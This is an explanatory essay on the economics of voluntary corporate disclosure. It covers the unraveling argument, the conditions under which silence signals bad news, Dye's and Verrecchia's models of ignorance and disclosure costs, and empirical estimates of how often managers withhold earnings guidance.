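# Verifiable disclosure, unraveling and strategic silence in corporate reporting

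## Why silence should count as bad news, and what that requires

Voluntary disclosure is a company's release of information that the law does not require it to publish. Managers know things about their company that outsiders don't, such as which product tests went badly, how many customers left last quarter and what the lawyers think of a pending suit. They must report some of this, but they can choose whether to disclose much of the rest, and they have an obvious interest in showing the flattering part. Investors, customers, regulators and auditors therefore have to decide what to conclude about the information a company leaves out.

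The standard argument in economics is that if companies can prove what they know at no cost, nearly all of them will reveal nearly everything, because outsiders will treat silence as bad news. Economists call the chain of inference behind this prediction unraveling. Real companies reveal much less, so the argument is most useful as a benchmark. When a company stays silent, either the news is bad or one of the argument's conditions has failed.

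The alternative to unraveling is the "lemons" problem, which George Akerlof described in 1970 with used cars as his example. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, all cars sell at one price, and the owners of good cars keep them off the market because that price is too low. Whether a market reaches this outcome or full disclosure depends first on what kind of statement sellers can make.

### Statements that outsiders can check

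A verifiable disclosure is a statement the audience can check, so the company can withhold it but cannot falsify it. An audited revenue figure comes close to this. Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make and that nobody can check, such as the slogan "the name you can trust". When every company wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible, such talk carries no information, because the worst company can print the slogan as easily as the best.

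Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a doctor to show which claims can be verified. A doctor can state which medical school he attended, where he ranked in his class and how many malpractice suits he is fighting, and a patient can check each of these. If he calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, the claim is useless as evidence, mainly because it doesn't specify what "best" means, so nobody can tell what would make it false. He might also have a true and detailed case to make about his ulcer research, but the patient could need four years of medical training to follow it.

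A statement can count as verifiable even if the check comes after the sale. A diamond seller can put the weight in writing and promise to take the stone back if an objective party finds that it weighs less. If the diamond weighs one ounce, he can also be truthful but vague and say that it weighs at least half an ounce, or he can say nothing. He cannot make a false statement, so he chooses only how much of the truth to tell.

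Most corporate statements probably fall somewhere between proof and slogans. In *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, Jiang adds costly misreporting as a third case, in which managers can misreport what they saw, but at a cost. The unraveling argument applies only to verifiable disclosure.

### The unraveling argument

Suppose a company's quality can be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, with each grade equally likely. Every company knows its own grade and can prove it for free. Investors know this, and they pay what they expect each company to be worth. The silence price is what they pay for a company that says nothing.

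Suppose every company stays silent. Investors can only price them all at the average grade, which is 3. A company of grade 5 could then get two points more by proving its grade, and a company of grade 4 could get one point more, so both reveal. A company of grade 3 would get the same price either way, so it has no reason to reveal yet. But investors can infer that the 4s and 5s have revealed, so they lower what they will pay for the companies that are still silent. The same step then repeats down the scale.

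| Grades still silent | Silence price | Grades that gain by revealing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

At the last step, silence implies grade 1, and a grade 1 company gets the same price whether or not it discloses. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) uses the same five numbers in a laboratory game and derives the equilibrium in the table, in which senders report every number above 1 and receivers who see a blank guess 1. On a continuous scale, the price of a silent company takes infinitely many steps to fall, but it still converges to the lowest value. In Jiang's example, company values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that price falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on towards zero.

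These rounds are a way to find the one state in which no company wants to change what it is doing, and they don't have to actually happen. We can also find that state more directly. A company worth more than the silence price would speak, so no silent company is worth more than that price. But the silence price is the average worth of the silent companies, and if none of them is above the average, they must all have the same grade. That grade has to be the lowest, because if the silence price were 3, companies of grades 1 and 2 would go silent too.

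Jiang writes the same thing as an equation. Call the disclosure threshold v\*: companies worth more than v\* reveal, and those worth less stay silent. A company exactly at the threshold must be indifferent, so

v\* = E[v | v ≤ v\*],

where the right-hand side is the expected value of a company given that it lies at or below the threshold. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1 that expectation is v\*/2, and the only number equal to its own half is zero. Many later models of silence start from this equation and add a term to it, which lets the threshold settle somewhere above the bottom.

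Being vague does not help a company either, as long as precise proof is available. In Grossman's example, a monopolist sells boxes that may hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. If he labels a box "at least six apples", the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because with seven he could have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, she concludes that an unlabelled box holds none. She only needs to consider which sellers would profit from writing a given label, so she can reason this way even when a company or product is new and has no track record.

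### Who contributed what

Surveys of the full-disclosure result usually begin with W. Kip Viscusi's 1978 work. Jin and colleagues list him first among its originators, as do Harbaugh and To (2017) in *False Modesty*. Harbaugh and To also cite him for the first qualification, that when messages cost something, a seller with mediocre news may not find it worth sending one.

Grossman and Hart (1980) took the next step in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, which analyzes tender offers under a rule that makes the bidder state its purpose. In a tender offer, a bidder offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders. Grossman presents his 1981 theorem as a generalization of their result.

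Grossman showed that the argument does not depend on competition. When there are many sellers, a good seller whom buyers lump in with the bad ones will disclose his quality to get a better price. But Grossman found that a monopolist also discloses everything, even in the case that seems most favorable to concealment, where he sells to strangers who will never buy from him again and cannot warn anyone else. He then asked what happens when quality is impossible to prove but its results are easy to see. A lawyer cannot prove her skill to a client, but she can offer to charge $10,000 if she wins and $1,000 if she loses. Offering less than a full warranty makes buyers suspicious, just as leaving the label off the box does. Grossman was surprised that sellers do not use warranties more, noting that people buy theft insurance but never from the firm that sold them the burglar alarm.

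Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with a more general model, which he called the persuasion game. A salesman holds facts about his product. He may report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport one, and the buyer then decides how much to buy. Milgrom shows that the salesman discloses everything relevant in every equilibrium in which the buyer acts sensibly on whatever she hears. Without this condition, there is also a Nash equilibrium in which she ignores whatever he says and he therefore never says anything useful. Milgrom rules it out, arguing that no buyer would really throw away precise information that bears on her decision. In the equilibrium that remains, she treats the salesman with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever he withholds is unfavorable.

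He also looked at a buyer with limited attention, who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then shows the most favorable ones, up to her limit, so disclosure is no longer full. But the buyer can still infer that every fact the salesman left out is no better than the weakest one he showed.

Such skepticism is demanding for the audience, and Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between informants could replace it. Courts and newspapers rely partly on the hope that it can. A strategically sophisticated decisionmaker who knows the relevant variables and what the interested parties want may need only one informant, because she can use skepticism to infer the truth. For a decisionmaker without these advantages, adding informants is generally not enough, though it can help if their interests are sufficiently opposed.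 Gentzkow and Kamenica state the condition most simply: whatever the truth is, at least one informant must want it known. Two companies in the same industry may both prefer to keep quiet about a hazard their products share, and then a customer who hears from both is no better off than one who hears from a single company. A short seller, who profits when a share price falls, has a motive to reveal the hazard, provided he can get the evidence.

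### The conditions, as checks to make

A reader who wants to treat a particular silence as bad news can put the assumptions of the argument as six questions.

1. Does the company have the information, and do outsiders know that it does? Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. If he may not have counted, an unlabelled box could be an honest blank, and the silence price rises. Milgrom needed an even stronger assumption, that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders must also know that the question exists. Grossman gives the example of a house, which can have so many possible defects that a buyer has no idea what to ask about.

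2. Is telling cheap? In the last step of the five-grade example, a company of grade 2 gains only half a point by speaking, so any disclosure cost above half a point keeps it quiet. Grossman says plainly that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

3. Is the evidence genuine and precise? If a company of grade 1 can forge a certificate for grade 5, certificates turn back into slogans. Precision is easier to overlook. Suppose that the only available certificate says "grade 3 or better". The companies that hold one sell for 4, the average of 3, 4 and 5, and the best company has no means of separating itself from the merely adequate.

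4. Does everyone receive the evidence, and in time? The model has one audience, which hears everything at the moment when it sets the price. Investors who trade before the news reaches them have nothing to be skeptical about yet, and a company that might plausibly speak next month has given them a reason not to assume the worst today.

5. Does the audience draw the inference? Each step in the table relies on investors marking down the companies that remain silent. If they go on paying 3 for silence, companies of grade 1, 2 and 3 can all stay quiet at no loss. Jin and colleagues found that laboratory subjects were not skeptical enough.

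6. Does the audience know in which direction the company wants to be judged? Grossman and Milgrom both assume that every seller wants buyers to think the quality higher. Many corporate facts have two audiences. A company may want its shareholders to believe that profits are high and its labor union to believe that they are low. When it declines to publish the profits of one factory, the shareholders may suspect a loss and the union a windfall, and the silence alone cannot tell an outsider which of them is closer to the truth.

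When a certificate is coarse, even senders with good news may prefer not to show it. Harbaugh and To study a sender whose quality lies anywhere between 0 and 1 and who can prove only that it meets some standard, say 0.4. The audience also has a private impression of the sender, such as word of mouth about a restaurant, which is more likely to be favorable the better the sender is. Suppose that nobody discloses, and that the audience would assume anyone who did had only just passed. A sender of quality 0.4 who shows the certificate then gets a valuation of 0.4. By staying silent and relying on the audience's impression, he can expect about 0.47, and better senders lose even more by disclosing. So everyone stays silent, and the audience never sees a disclosure that could contradict its assumption.

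In this example the silent outcome is possible only if the standard lies below 0.5. Adding a second certificate at 0.6 also rules it out, because senders who meet the higher standard always show it, and holders of the lower one then look good compared with the rest. As evidence, Harbaugh and To counted academic titles in the voicemail greetings of economics professors in one US state. In departments with doctoral programs, 6 of 128 professors used a title, compared with 33 of 121 in departments without them. That fits the model, but it would also fit a difference in manners between the two kinds of department. For someone assessing a company, the absence of an easily won certificate is weak evidence, but the absence of a demanding one is much stronger evidence if the company claims to be excellent.

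### When the audience also sets the terms

Treating silence as bad news assumes that a company with good news keeps the benefit of revealing it. Competing investors will bid the price of a company proven to be worth 5 up to 5. But some audiences have enough power to use what they learn to set the terms of a deal, and then the company may gain nothing from disclosing.

Suppose a company needs software that only one supplier sells. The software is worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 million dollars to the company, each equally likely, and the company can prove the figure from its internal accounts. If it proves that the software is worth 4 million, the supplier charges 4 million and the company is no better off than if it had not bought the software. The company therefore wants the supplier to think the figure is low, so the damaging interpretation of silence is that the figure is 5 million, the highest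 possible value rather than the lowest.

At least three different outcomes are stable here. In the first, no company reveals its value. The supplier's most profitable single price is 3 million, so companies that value the software at 4 or 5 million keep the difference, and those at 1 or 2 million don't buy. No company can do better by making a partial statement, because the supplier assumes that any such statement comes from a company with the highest value consistent with it. In the second outcome, every company reveals its value because the supplier charges 5 million to any company that stays silent, and the supplier captures the entire gain from trade. In the third, only companies at 1 and 2 million reveal their values. The supplier charges them exactly those amounts, still does best by charging the silent companies 3 million, and every company buys.

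Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, prove that this variety is general and that almost any degree of revelation can be an equilibrium. They compare voluntary disclosure with a case in which an outside body knows the company's figure and has bound itself in advance to some rule for passing information to the supplier. For any such rule, from full publication to none, voluntary disclosure has an equilibrium that gives both sides almost exactly the same average payoffs. The result mainly requires that the party with the information never strictly gains by revealing it fully. In addition, every possible statement must have a worst interpretation that no one who could make the statement would want the audience to adopt, and small changes in the audience's beliefs must not change its choices too much. There must also be many possible types, with none carrying much of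 the probability. The result still holds if the company sometimes gets to make the offer itself, so the audience need not have all the bargaining power.

The result does not hold in Grossman's and Milgrom's settings because the first requirement fails: in any group of silent sellers, the best one strictly prefers to be known for what it is. An outsider can therefore interpret a silence better by first finding out who would have kept the gain if the company had spoken. A listed company facing thousands of competing investors is close to Grossman's apple seller. A company negotiating with its only insurer or a dominant customer may be closer to the software buyer, and its refusal to open the books could then be consistent with almost any figure in them.

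The difference also matters for rules. In 2008 the US Congress barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly over concern that people free to share their results would in effect have to. Ali and colleagues find that in a monopoly insurance market, the freedom to disclose can leave customers better or worse off than a ban would, depending on which equilibrium the parties reach. Their theorem doesn't show which one that will be.

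## Working out what silence means when a company may know nothing or telling is costly

A company may stay silent for an innocent reason, either because it doesn't have the information or because it would lose something by publishing it. In the 1980s economists worked out how each reason affects the silence price, and we can calculate the effect in a simple example.

In this example, a large group of companies has values spread evenly between 0 and 100, so the average is 50. As before, managers want the highest price today, and investors pay what they expect a company to be worth.

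### When the company may have nothing to tell

Managers often have information, such as their own forecast of annual earnings, that would move the share price if they released it but would not change what the company later earns. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why they may withhold it even though competitors would gain little from it. In Dye's model, investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast at all. A company without a forecast can't prove that it has none, so a company with a bad forecast can pretend not to have one.

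Suppose that a share q of companies know nothing about their own value beyond what investors know. The rest know it exactly and can prove it for free. Call the disclosure threshold T and the silence price P. The silent group then has two parts:

- the companies that know nothing, which make up a share q of all companies and are worth 50 on average;
- the companies that know they are worth less than T, which make up a share (1 − q) × T/100 and are worth T/2 on average.

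The silence price is the average over both parts:

P = [50q + (1 − q) × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [q + (1 − q) × T/100].

Marinovic (2020), in *Estimating Disclosure Models*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford, gets the second equation from the company exactly at the threshold, which must again be indifferent, so P = T. Putting T in place of P and multiplying out gives

T² = q × (100 − T)², and therefore T = 100 × √q / (1 + √q).

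If a quarter of companies know nothing, √q is one half and the threshold is 33.3, which is also the price of a silent company. Half of all companies are silent, and half of those know their value. The silent companies that know their value are worth 16.7 on average and those that don't are worth 50 on average, so silent companies as a group are worth an average of 33.3, the price investors pay.

Even if only 1% of companies know nothing, the threshold is 9.1. Ten companies in a hundred are then silent, and nine of those ten are withholding. Unraveling stops there because each company that discloses raises the share of ignorant companies among those still silent. If the threshold were close to zero, nearly all silent companies would be ignorant ones, worth 50 on average, and a company that knew it was worth 5 would gain a lot by staying silent too.

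In this example, the share of companies that stay silent always equals √q, so an outsider who saw half of them stay silent could infer that q is 25%. Marinovic uses the same inference, with a bell-shaped distribution of values, to estimate how often real managers withhold information. The models take q as given, although a company can choose to stay uninformed.

In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) extended Dye's analysis and described a way to detect strategic withholding after the fact. Suppose that q is 25% and that a company knows it is worth 25. It stays silent and sells for 33.3. Investors then learn from another source, perhaps a competitor's results, that it can't be worth more than 50. With this lower maximum, the disclosure threshold falls to 16.7, so the company now gains by publishing its figure. When managers respond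 to bad news from outside by publishing evidence that things are better than investors feared, they have probably been holding that evidence back. But they may have obtained it only in the meantime, so an auditor or regulator should check when the company first had the figure.

A company that has information one year is more likely to have it the next, which gives managers another reason to keep quiet. Marinovic's slides include a model in which a manager who knows nothing this period has a 50% chance of knowing nothing next period, compared with 20% for a manager who is informed now. We can apply these figures to the example, with q starting at 25%, about half the silent companies ignorant, and only one period left after this one. After a silence, investors put the chance of ignorance next period at about 35%, which gives a silence price of 37. After a disclosure, they put it at 20%, which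 gives a silence price of 31. Disclosing today therefore lowers the price a company would get by staying silent next period, so a company worth slightly more than today's silence price may stay silent now.

### When telling is costly

The other explanation for silence, that disclosure is costly, came first. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, studied sellers who disclose the quality of what they sell, and Robert Verrecchia applied a similar idea to managers and share prices in 1983. In both models, everyone knows that the company has the information, but revealing it costs an amount c.

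A company worth v ends up with v − c if it speaks and P if it stays silent, so the threshold is T = P + c. The silent companies are now simply those worth less than T, and with values spread evenly they are worth T/2 on average. Setting P = T/2 gives

T = 2c and P = c, as long as c is below 50.

If disclosure costs 10, every company worth less than 20 stays silent and sells for 10. A company worth 19 loses 9 by staying silent, but it would lose 10 by disclosing. Once disclosure costs 50, no company discloses, because even the best one would keep no more than the average price of 50 that it gets by staying silent.

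The calculation also shows why Jovanovic thought that markets produce too much disclosure. In the example, 80 of every 100 companies spend 10 each, an average of 8 per company across the whole group. The average price before this cost is 50 with or without disclosure, so the spending only changes which companies get the money. Jovanovic reached the same conclusion for information that has some wider social use, and argued for subsidizing sales without disclosure. He also warned that the result seemed to depend on special features of his model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality.

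Bad news can come late because the cost of disclosing it falls over time. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of lecture slides on that paper, notes that information may become less useful to competitors as it ages, and that the disclosure threshold falls with the cost. If the cost in the example drops from 10 to 4, the threshold drops from 20 to 8, and companies worth between 8 and 20 then publish what they had withheld.

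### What silence proves in each case

When disclosure has a known cost and every company knows its own value, an investor can be sure that a silent company is worth less than 20 and that its managers know it. She can't conclude that the news is terrible, because companies worth between 10 and 20 stay silent even though the market underprices them.

When a company may know nothing, its silence doesn't prove anything. If the chance that a company knows nothing (q) is 25%, one silent company in three is worth more than the 33.3 investors pay for it, and a few are worth more than 90. Every company that deliberately withholds information gains, because it is worth less than investors pay. The silent companies that know nothing bear the loss, since they are worth 50 on average and sell for 33.3.

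Most real companies could attribute their silence either to having no information or to the cost of disclosing it. With q at 25% and c at 10, the equation for P in Dye's model still holds, but the threshold is now P + 10. Solving the two together gives a threshold of about 44 and a silence price of about 34. The general equation for this combination in *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives the same numbers.

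| Companies that know nothing | Disclosure cost | Threshold | Silence price | Companies that stay silent | Silent companies that know their value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 0 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 10% | 90% |
| 0% | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20% | 100% |
| 25% | 10 | 44.1 | 34.1 | 58% | 57% |

A disclosure cost of 10 raises the disclosure threshold by 20 when every company is informed, but by only about 11 when a quarter of companies are ignorant. In the second case, the cost hardly changes the price investors pay for silent companies, because the companies it newly silences are worth between 33 and 44, close to what investors were already paying. An investor who didn't know about the cost could therefore price silent companies almost correctly but badly underestimate how many of them are withholding information.

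Greater uncertainty about value reduces silence in the cost model but not in the ignorance model, which suggests a way to tell them apart. Suppose that values run from 0 to 200 instead of 0 to 100. If ignorance is the only reason for silence, the threshold also doubles and half the companies still say nothing. If a cost of 10 is the only reason, the threshold stays at 20 and the silent share falls from 20% to 10%. In principle, a rise in disclosure when business becomes more volatile therefore suggests that companies are silent because of costs. According to Bertomeu and colleagues, the empirical evidence on uncertainty and disclosure is mixed. They suggest that companies may also become less sure how disclosure would affect them, as happened during the COVID-19 outbreak, and that this makes them disclose less.

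### Where the costs come from

Sending a report to investors costs almost nothing now, and companies already produce many figures for internal use or for tax, but having information verified can still be expensive. The cost economists discuss most is the proprietary cost, the harm a company suffers when competitors, customers or regulators use what it reveals. For example, a rival could use a list of the company's largest customers to approach them.

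Lawsuits can make disclosure more or less attractive. A forecast that turns out wrong may lead to a suit, which adds to the cost of speaking. But shareholders also sue when bad news surprises them, which penalizes silence. Suppose q is 25%, speaking is free, and a manager who knew and said nothing expects to lose 10. The threshold falls from 33.3 to 24.1, but the silence price rises to 34.1, the same price that a disclosure cost of 10 would produce without the penalty. Both raise the silent group's average value, the penalty by removing companies worth between 24 and 33 and the cost by adding companies worth between 33 and 44. An outsider therefore can't tell from the silence price alone whether the law is encouraging or discouraging disclosure.

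Proprietary costs are hard to study because researchers can't observe them. Many have used the number and size of competitors in an industry as a substitute, but Li, Lin and Zhang (2018) explain in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* that this measure is ambiguous, because more competition can go with either higher or lower proprietary costs, depending for instance on whether the threat comes from existing rivals or new ones. Even a clear case of concealment can have two explanations. A company that won't publish profits for each of its divisions may be hiding a very profitable one from competitors. But since its average profit is public, it must also be hiding a weak division, and its managers may want to keep shareholders from asking about that one.

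Li and colleagues instead used changes in trade secrets law. Since the 1970s, courts in some US states have adopted the "inevitable disclosure doctrine", which lets an employer stop an employee from taking a job at another company where he would inevitably use the first employer's secrets. This affects disclosure, probably because a company gives away more by publishing its secrets when rivals can no longer learn them by hiring its staff. The researchers looked at whether companies named their customers in their reports. A company always knows who its customers are, so it can't claim ignorance, and the names matter more to competitors than to investors.

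After a state adopted the doctrine, companies there disclosed less about who their customers were. The effect was stronger in industries where new competitors were a threat and among companies that depended less on outside finance, and so had less to lose with investors. Because states adopted the doctrine at different times, a national change is less likely to explain the result.

The same companies became more open about some other subjects. *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward‐looking financial information* examines the same court rulings and finds that managers issued earnings forecasts more often and further ahead. Glaeser (2018), in *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, similarly found that companies that began to rely more on trade secrets released less proprietary information and more of other kinds, and became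 less transparent on balance. A customer or regulator should therefore be careful about inferring from a company's general openness that it is open about the fact in question. An unusual amount of financial guidance might even accompany more secrecy about products and customers.

### One random cost in place of two explanations

Bertomeu and colleagues argue that ignorance and cost are the same kind of obstacle. In their theory, each company has its own disclosure cost, which its manager knows and investors don't. A company with no information counts as having an infinite cost. The theory becomes Dye's model if each company's cost is either zero or infinite, and Verrecchia's if all companies have the same cost. The cost can also be negative, when a company benefits from disclosing apart from the effect of the news on its price.

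A company speaks if v − c is at least P. The silence price is then the average value of the companies for which this isn't true:

P = E[v | v < P + c].

When costs differ, each company has its own disclosure threshold, P + c. Suppose that half the companies in our example can disclose for free and the other half face a cost of 40. The equation gives a silence price of 28.3, so the first half disclose if they are worth more than 28.3 and the second half only if they are worth more than 68.3. A company worth 30 that can disclose for free therefore publishes its figure, while a company worth 65 that faces the cost stays silent. About 52% of companies disclose, compared with 60% if they all faced the average cost of 20. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that, when costs follow a bell-shaped distribution, more uncertainty about the cost reduces disclosure if the average cost is low enough or the uncertainty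 is already large.

Full revelation can be an equilibrium even with disclosure costs. If the worst possible company is worth zero, this happens exactly when no company's disclosure cost exceeds its value. A fixed cost of 10 fails this test, because a company worth 5 would end up with −5 by disclosing. But if disclosing costs each company 10% of its value, the condition holds and unraveling continues until every company discloses.

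This proportional cost also connects disclosure to Akerlof's market for lemons. Speaking corresponds to keeping the car, and staying silent corresponds to selling it at the common price. An owner who loses 10% of the car's value by keeping it still prefers to keep it at any price that buyers could justify. The same equation therefore implies that every company reveals its value and that nobody sells a used car.

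If the proportional cost rises to 60%, there are two equilibria. If investors value a silent company at zero, every company discloses and keeps 40% of its value. If they value a silent company at 50, even the best company, worth 100, would get only 40 by disclosing, so every company stays silent and 50 is the correct average. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what investors expect, so two outsiders could reasonably put very different values on the same company's silence.

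Bertomeu and colleagues choose between equilibria with a test that Joseph Farrell proposed in 1993 for cheap talk. Suppose investors price silent companies at zero, and a manager who has not disclosed tells them that his company belongs to the group that would rather sell at 50 than reveal. Every company belongs to that group, since none could keep more than 40 by revealing, and the group's average value is 50. The claim fits his incentives, so investors have reason to believe it. The test always selects the equilibrium with the least disclosure and the highest price for silent companies, so full revelation survives only when it is the only equilibrium.

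This choice removes some strange results. In one example, the cost is fixed at 3 and companies come from two populations, one generally worth more than the other. Silence prices of about 2.9, 3.7 and 5.8 are all equilibria, and at the middle price, a higher cost leads to more disclosure. But the test depends on investors accepting a self-serving explanation whenever it is logically consistent, and it's not obvious that real investors do. A more cautious approach is to treat the highest silence price as a ceiling, since no equilibrium supports paying more for a silent company.

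Every company may disclose even when disclosure has a cost. In our example, the cost does keep some companies silent, because a company at threshold T gains only T/2 by separating itself from those below it, and this gain shrinks as T falls. If very large losses are possible, the gain may never fall below the cost. Bertomeu and colleagues work through a distribution with no lower limit and a high frequency of extreme values. There, the company at the threshold is always worth at least 1 more than the average of those below it, so a fixed cost of less than 1 can't keep any group of companies silent. For an outsider, modest disclosure costs are therefore a less convincing explanation for silence when a company could be hiding something disastrous.

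Bertomeu and colleagues' most surprising result is that full revelation becomes possible again if companies can publicly waste money. A company worth 5 that would have to pay 10 for verification instead spends 5 on something that verifies nothing, and investors correctly infer its value from the amount. This leaves the company with nothing, but paying for verification would have left it with less. In Dye's setting, an ignorant company would show that it was ignorant by spending 50, its entire expected value. Bertomeu and colleagues themselves doubt that managers would settle on this arrangement. By contrast, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2018), in *A Model of Voluntary Managerial Disclosure*, prove that full revelation is never an equilibrium when investors are unsure whether the manager is informed and ignorant managers cannot show that they are ignorant. Their example is a manager whose study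 of a new product may have been inconclusive.

### What earnings forecasts suggest about the cost

Both older models predict that no company will ever publish news below some threshold. Bertomeu and colleagues checked this against managers' forecasts of annual earnings per share. They subtracted what analysts expected from each forecast and divided by the standard deviation of actual earnings. The average forecast was 0.21 standard deviations above expectations, so managers lean towards good news. But many forecasts were below expectations, some far below. A fixed cost of disclosure can't explain this, because a company with bad news would be paying to get a lower price than it would get by staying silent.

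Nobody observes the forecasts that managers decide not to publish, so to estimate the costs, the researchers used the earnings that companies reported later, which are public whether or not a manager issued a forecast. If managers' expectations are right on average, actual earnings equal the manager's private expectation plus an unpredictable error. The researchers then used a probit, a standard statistical model of yes-or-no decisions, to relate whether a manager had issued a forecast to the company's later earnings, in a sample of 19,060 company-years.

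The estimated probability that a manager issues a forecast is Φ(−0.408 + 0.103 × surprise), where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. This is about 34% when earnings match analysts' expectations, 38% when they are one standard deviation higher and 30% when they are one standard deviation lower. Managers with good news are therefore only slightly more likely to issue a forecast.

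The silence price is set so that the news in published forecasts and the news behind the silences average to zero. It is −0.11 standard deviations, so a company that issues no forecast deserves only a small discount. The estimated disclosure cost averages 1.77 standard deviations of earnings, and it varies across companies and years with a standard deviation of 4.04. About a third of the costs are therefore negative, meaning that the manager gains something by publishing a forecast apart from the effect on the price. Without these negative costs, the model could not explain forecasts below the silence price, because a manager with a cost of zero or more would never publish one.

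Managers' private expectations vary much less, with a standard deviation of 0.65. On these estimates, news accounts for only about 2.5% of the variation in what managers stand to gain by disclosing. The rest is labeled "cost", which here includes everything else that affects the decision. Marinovic notes that a company that issued a forecast last time is more likely to issue one again, so much of the estimated cost may be company policy. If so, silence from a company that abruptly stops forecasting is more informative than silence from one that never started, and pooling all company-years would hide the difference.

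The estimate also assumes that a company's disclosure cost is unrelated to its news. That could easily be wrong for proprietary costs, since a company especially wouldn't want competitors to learn about a very profitable product. When Bertomeu and colleagues allow the two to be correlated, the data no longer determine a single answer. If costs rise strongly with good news, the same forecasts could come from companies with high average costs or from companies that on average benefit from disclosure. They can rule out only correlations below about −0.15.

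They also argue that ignorance alone can't explain the data, because managers often issue no forecast before slightly good earnings. This argument is less persuasive, because a manager who had no forecast would also have been silent, and earnings could have turned out slightly good anyway. The bad news that managers did publish is better evidence against Dye's model, in which no manager would release a forecast below the threshold.

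Some managers may also forecast bad news because they don't want the highest possible share price. Warren Buffett told Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders in 1988 that significant overvaluation bothered him as much as undervaluation. Hummel and colleagues study managers whose preferred share price depends on the company's true value. When that dependence is strong enough, managers publish very good and very bad news and withhold moderate news. Hummel and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies were more likely to disclose extremely bad news than moderately bad news, though none of it formally tested their model. The probit can't test for this pattern because it assumes that the chance of a forecast rises steadily with earnings. If Hummel and colleagues are right, investors who hear nothing from such a company should expect moderate news rather than very bad news.

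## Reading earnings guidance for withheld bad news

Earnings guidance is a forecast that managers publish of their own company's profit, for example that next year's earnings will be between $2.10 and $2.30 a share. Economists often study guidance to measure withholding because US law doesn't require it, so managers are free to stay silent. Each forecast is also dated, and the company has to report its actual profit within months, so researchers can compare both the forecasts and the silences with what happened.

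Managers also have reason to be careful because their forecasts can later be checked against actual earnings. When that check is years away, good news is less reliable. *Managers' Forecasts of Long-Term Growth in Earnings* finds that favorable growth forecasts are on average uninformative cheap talk, while unfavorable ones contain new information about a company's growth. The evidence below therefore comes mostly from forecasts for the coming quarter or year.

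### Inferring withholding from a record of silences

A single year without a forecast can't show whether a manager knew anything, but a record of several years can give some indication. Suppose two companies each published forecasts in five of the last ten years. One forecast for five straight years and then stopped, while the other switched back and forth almost every year. If news varies independently from year to year, five straight years of bad news are unlikely, so the company that stopped has probably become unable or unwilling to forecast at all. Scattered gaps look more like managers withholding bad news in particular years.

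Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How often do managers withhold information?*, turned this kind of reasoning into an estimate, using managers' annual earnings forecasts. In their version of Dye's model, a manager who has information this year is likely to have it next year too. Marinovic sets out the calculation for a simplified version. Given some assumption about how long ignorance lasts, the model assigns a probability to each year of a company's record:

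- for a year with a forecast, the chance that the manager was informed, multiplied by the likelihood of that particular news, provided it lies above the disclosure threshold;
- for a silent year, the chance that he was uninformed, plus the chance that he was informed and his news fell below the threshold.

The researcher multiplies the probabilities for each year to get the probability of the whole record, then chooses the assumptions that make it highest. The disclosure threshold changes from year to year as investors' beliefs about whether the manager is informed change.

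A calculation with this model shows how much the order of the silences matters. Suppose an informed manager has a 10% chance of being uninformed next year, an uninformed manager has an 80% chance of staying uninformed, and managers think only about today's price. News follows a bell curve, and the silence price is measured in standard deviations of the news.

| Silent years since the last forecast | Chance the manager is uninformed, before this silence | Silence price, below average | Chance that this silence is withholding |
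|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.90 | 62% |
| 2 | 36% | 0.40 | 38% |
| 3 | 54% | 0.25 | 26% |
| 4 | 62% | 0.19 | 21% |

Investors are by far most suspicious of the first silence after a forecast. By the fourth, they mostly believe the manager has nothing to say, and they discount the stock only slightly.

When managers' ignorance persists from year to year, the overall estimate of withholding is also lower. In this example, a third of managers are uninformed in an average year, and informed managers withhold about 25% of the time. If ignorance did not persist, informed managers would withhold 33% of the time with the same share of managers uninformed. The rate is lower with persistence because most informed managers work at companies that published guidance last year, where investors are likely to take a sudden silence as a sign of bad news.

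### What the estimates say

Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic estimate that managers face a disclosure friction 35% of the time, and that informed managers withhold their information 17% of the time. Out of every 100 company-years, then, about 35 have no forecast because of a friction, 11 have none because the manager is withholding, and 54 have a forecast. Withholding accounts for 11 of the 46 company-years without a forecast, which matches their third estimate, that managers have information in 24% of silent periods.

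If we ignored the order of the silences and treated each year as independent, a silence rate of 46% would imply that nearly half of the silences were strategic. Someone who looks only at how often a company is silent could therefore overestimate how much it is hiding.

The word "friction" covers more than a manager's lack of information. In an earlier study of quarterly guidance, Ma, Bertomeu and Marinovic define it as a case in which a manager cannot or will not disclose for reasons outside the model. A company whose lawyers forbid all forecasts would face a friction even if its managers knew next year's earnings exactly. The 24% is better understood as the share of silences that managers chose because of the news.

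According to Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic, strategic withholding raises investors' uncertainty about earnings by only 3%. This is presumably an average that includes many periods without any withholding, so a single instance could raise uncertainty much more. They also find that investors' skepticism towards silence reduces withholding by a third.

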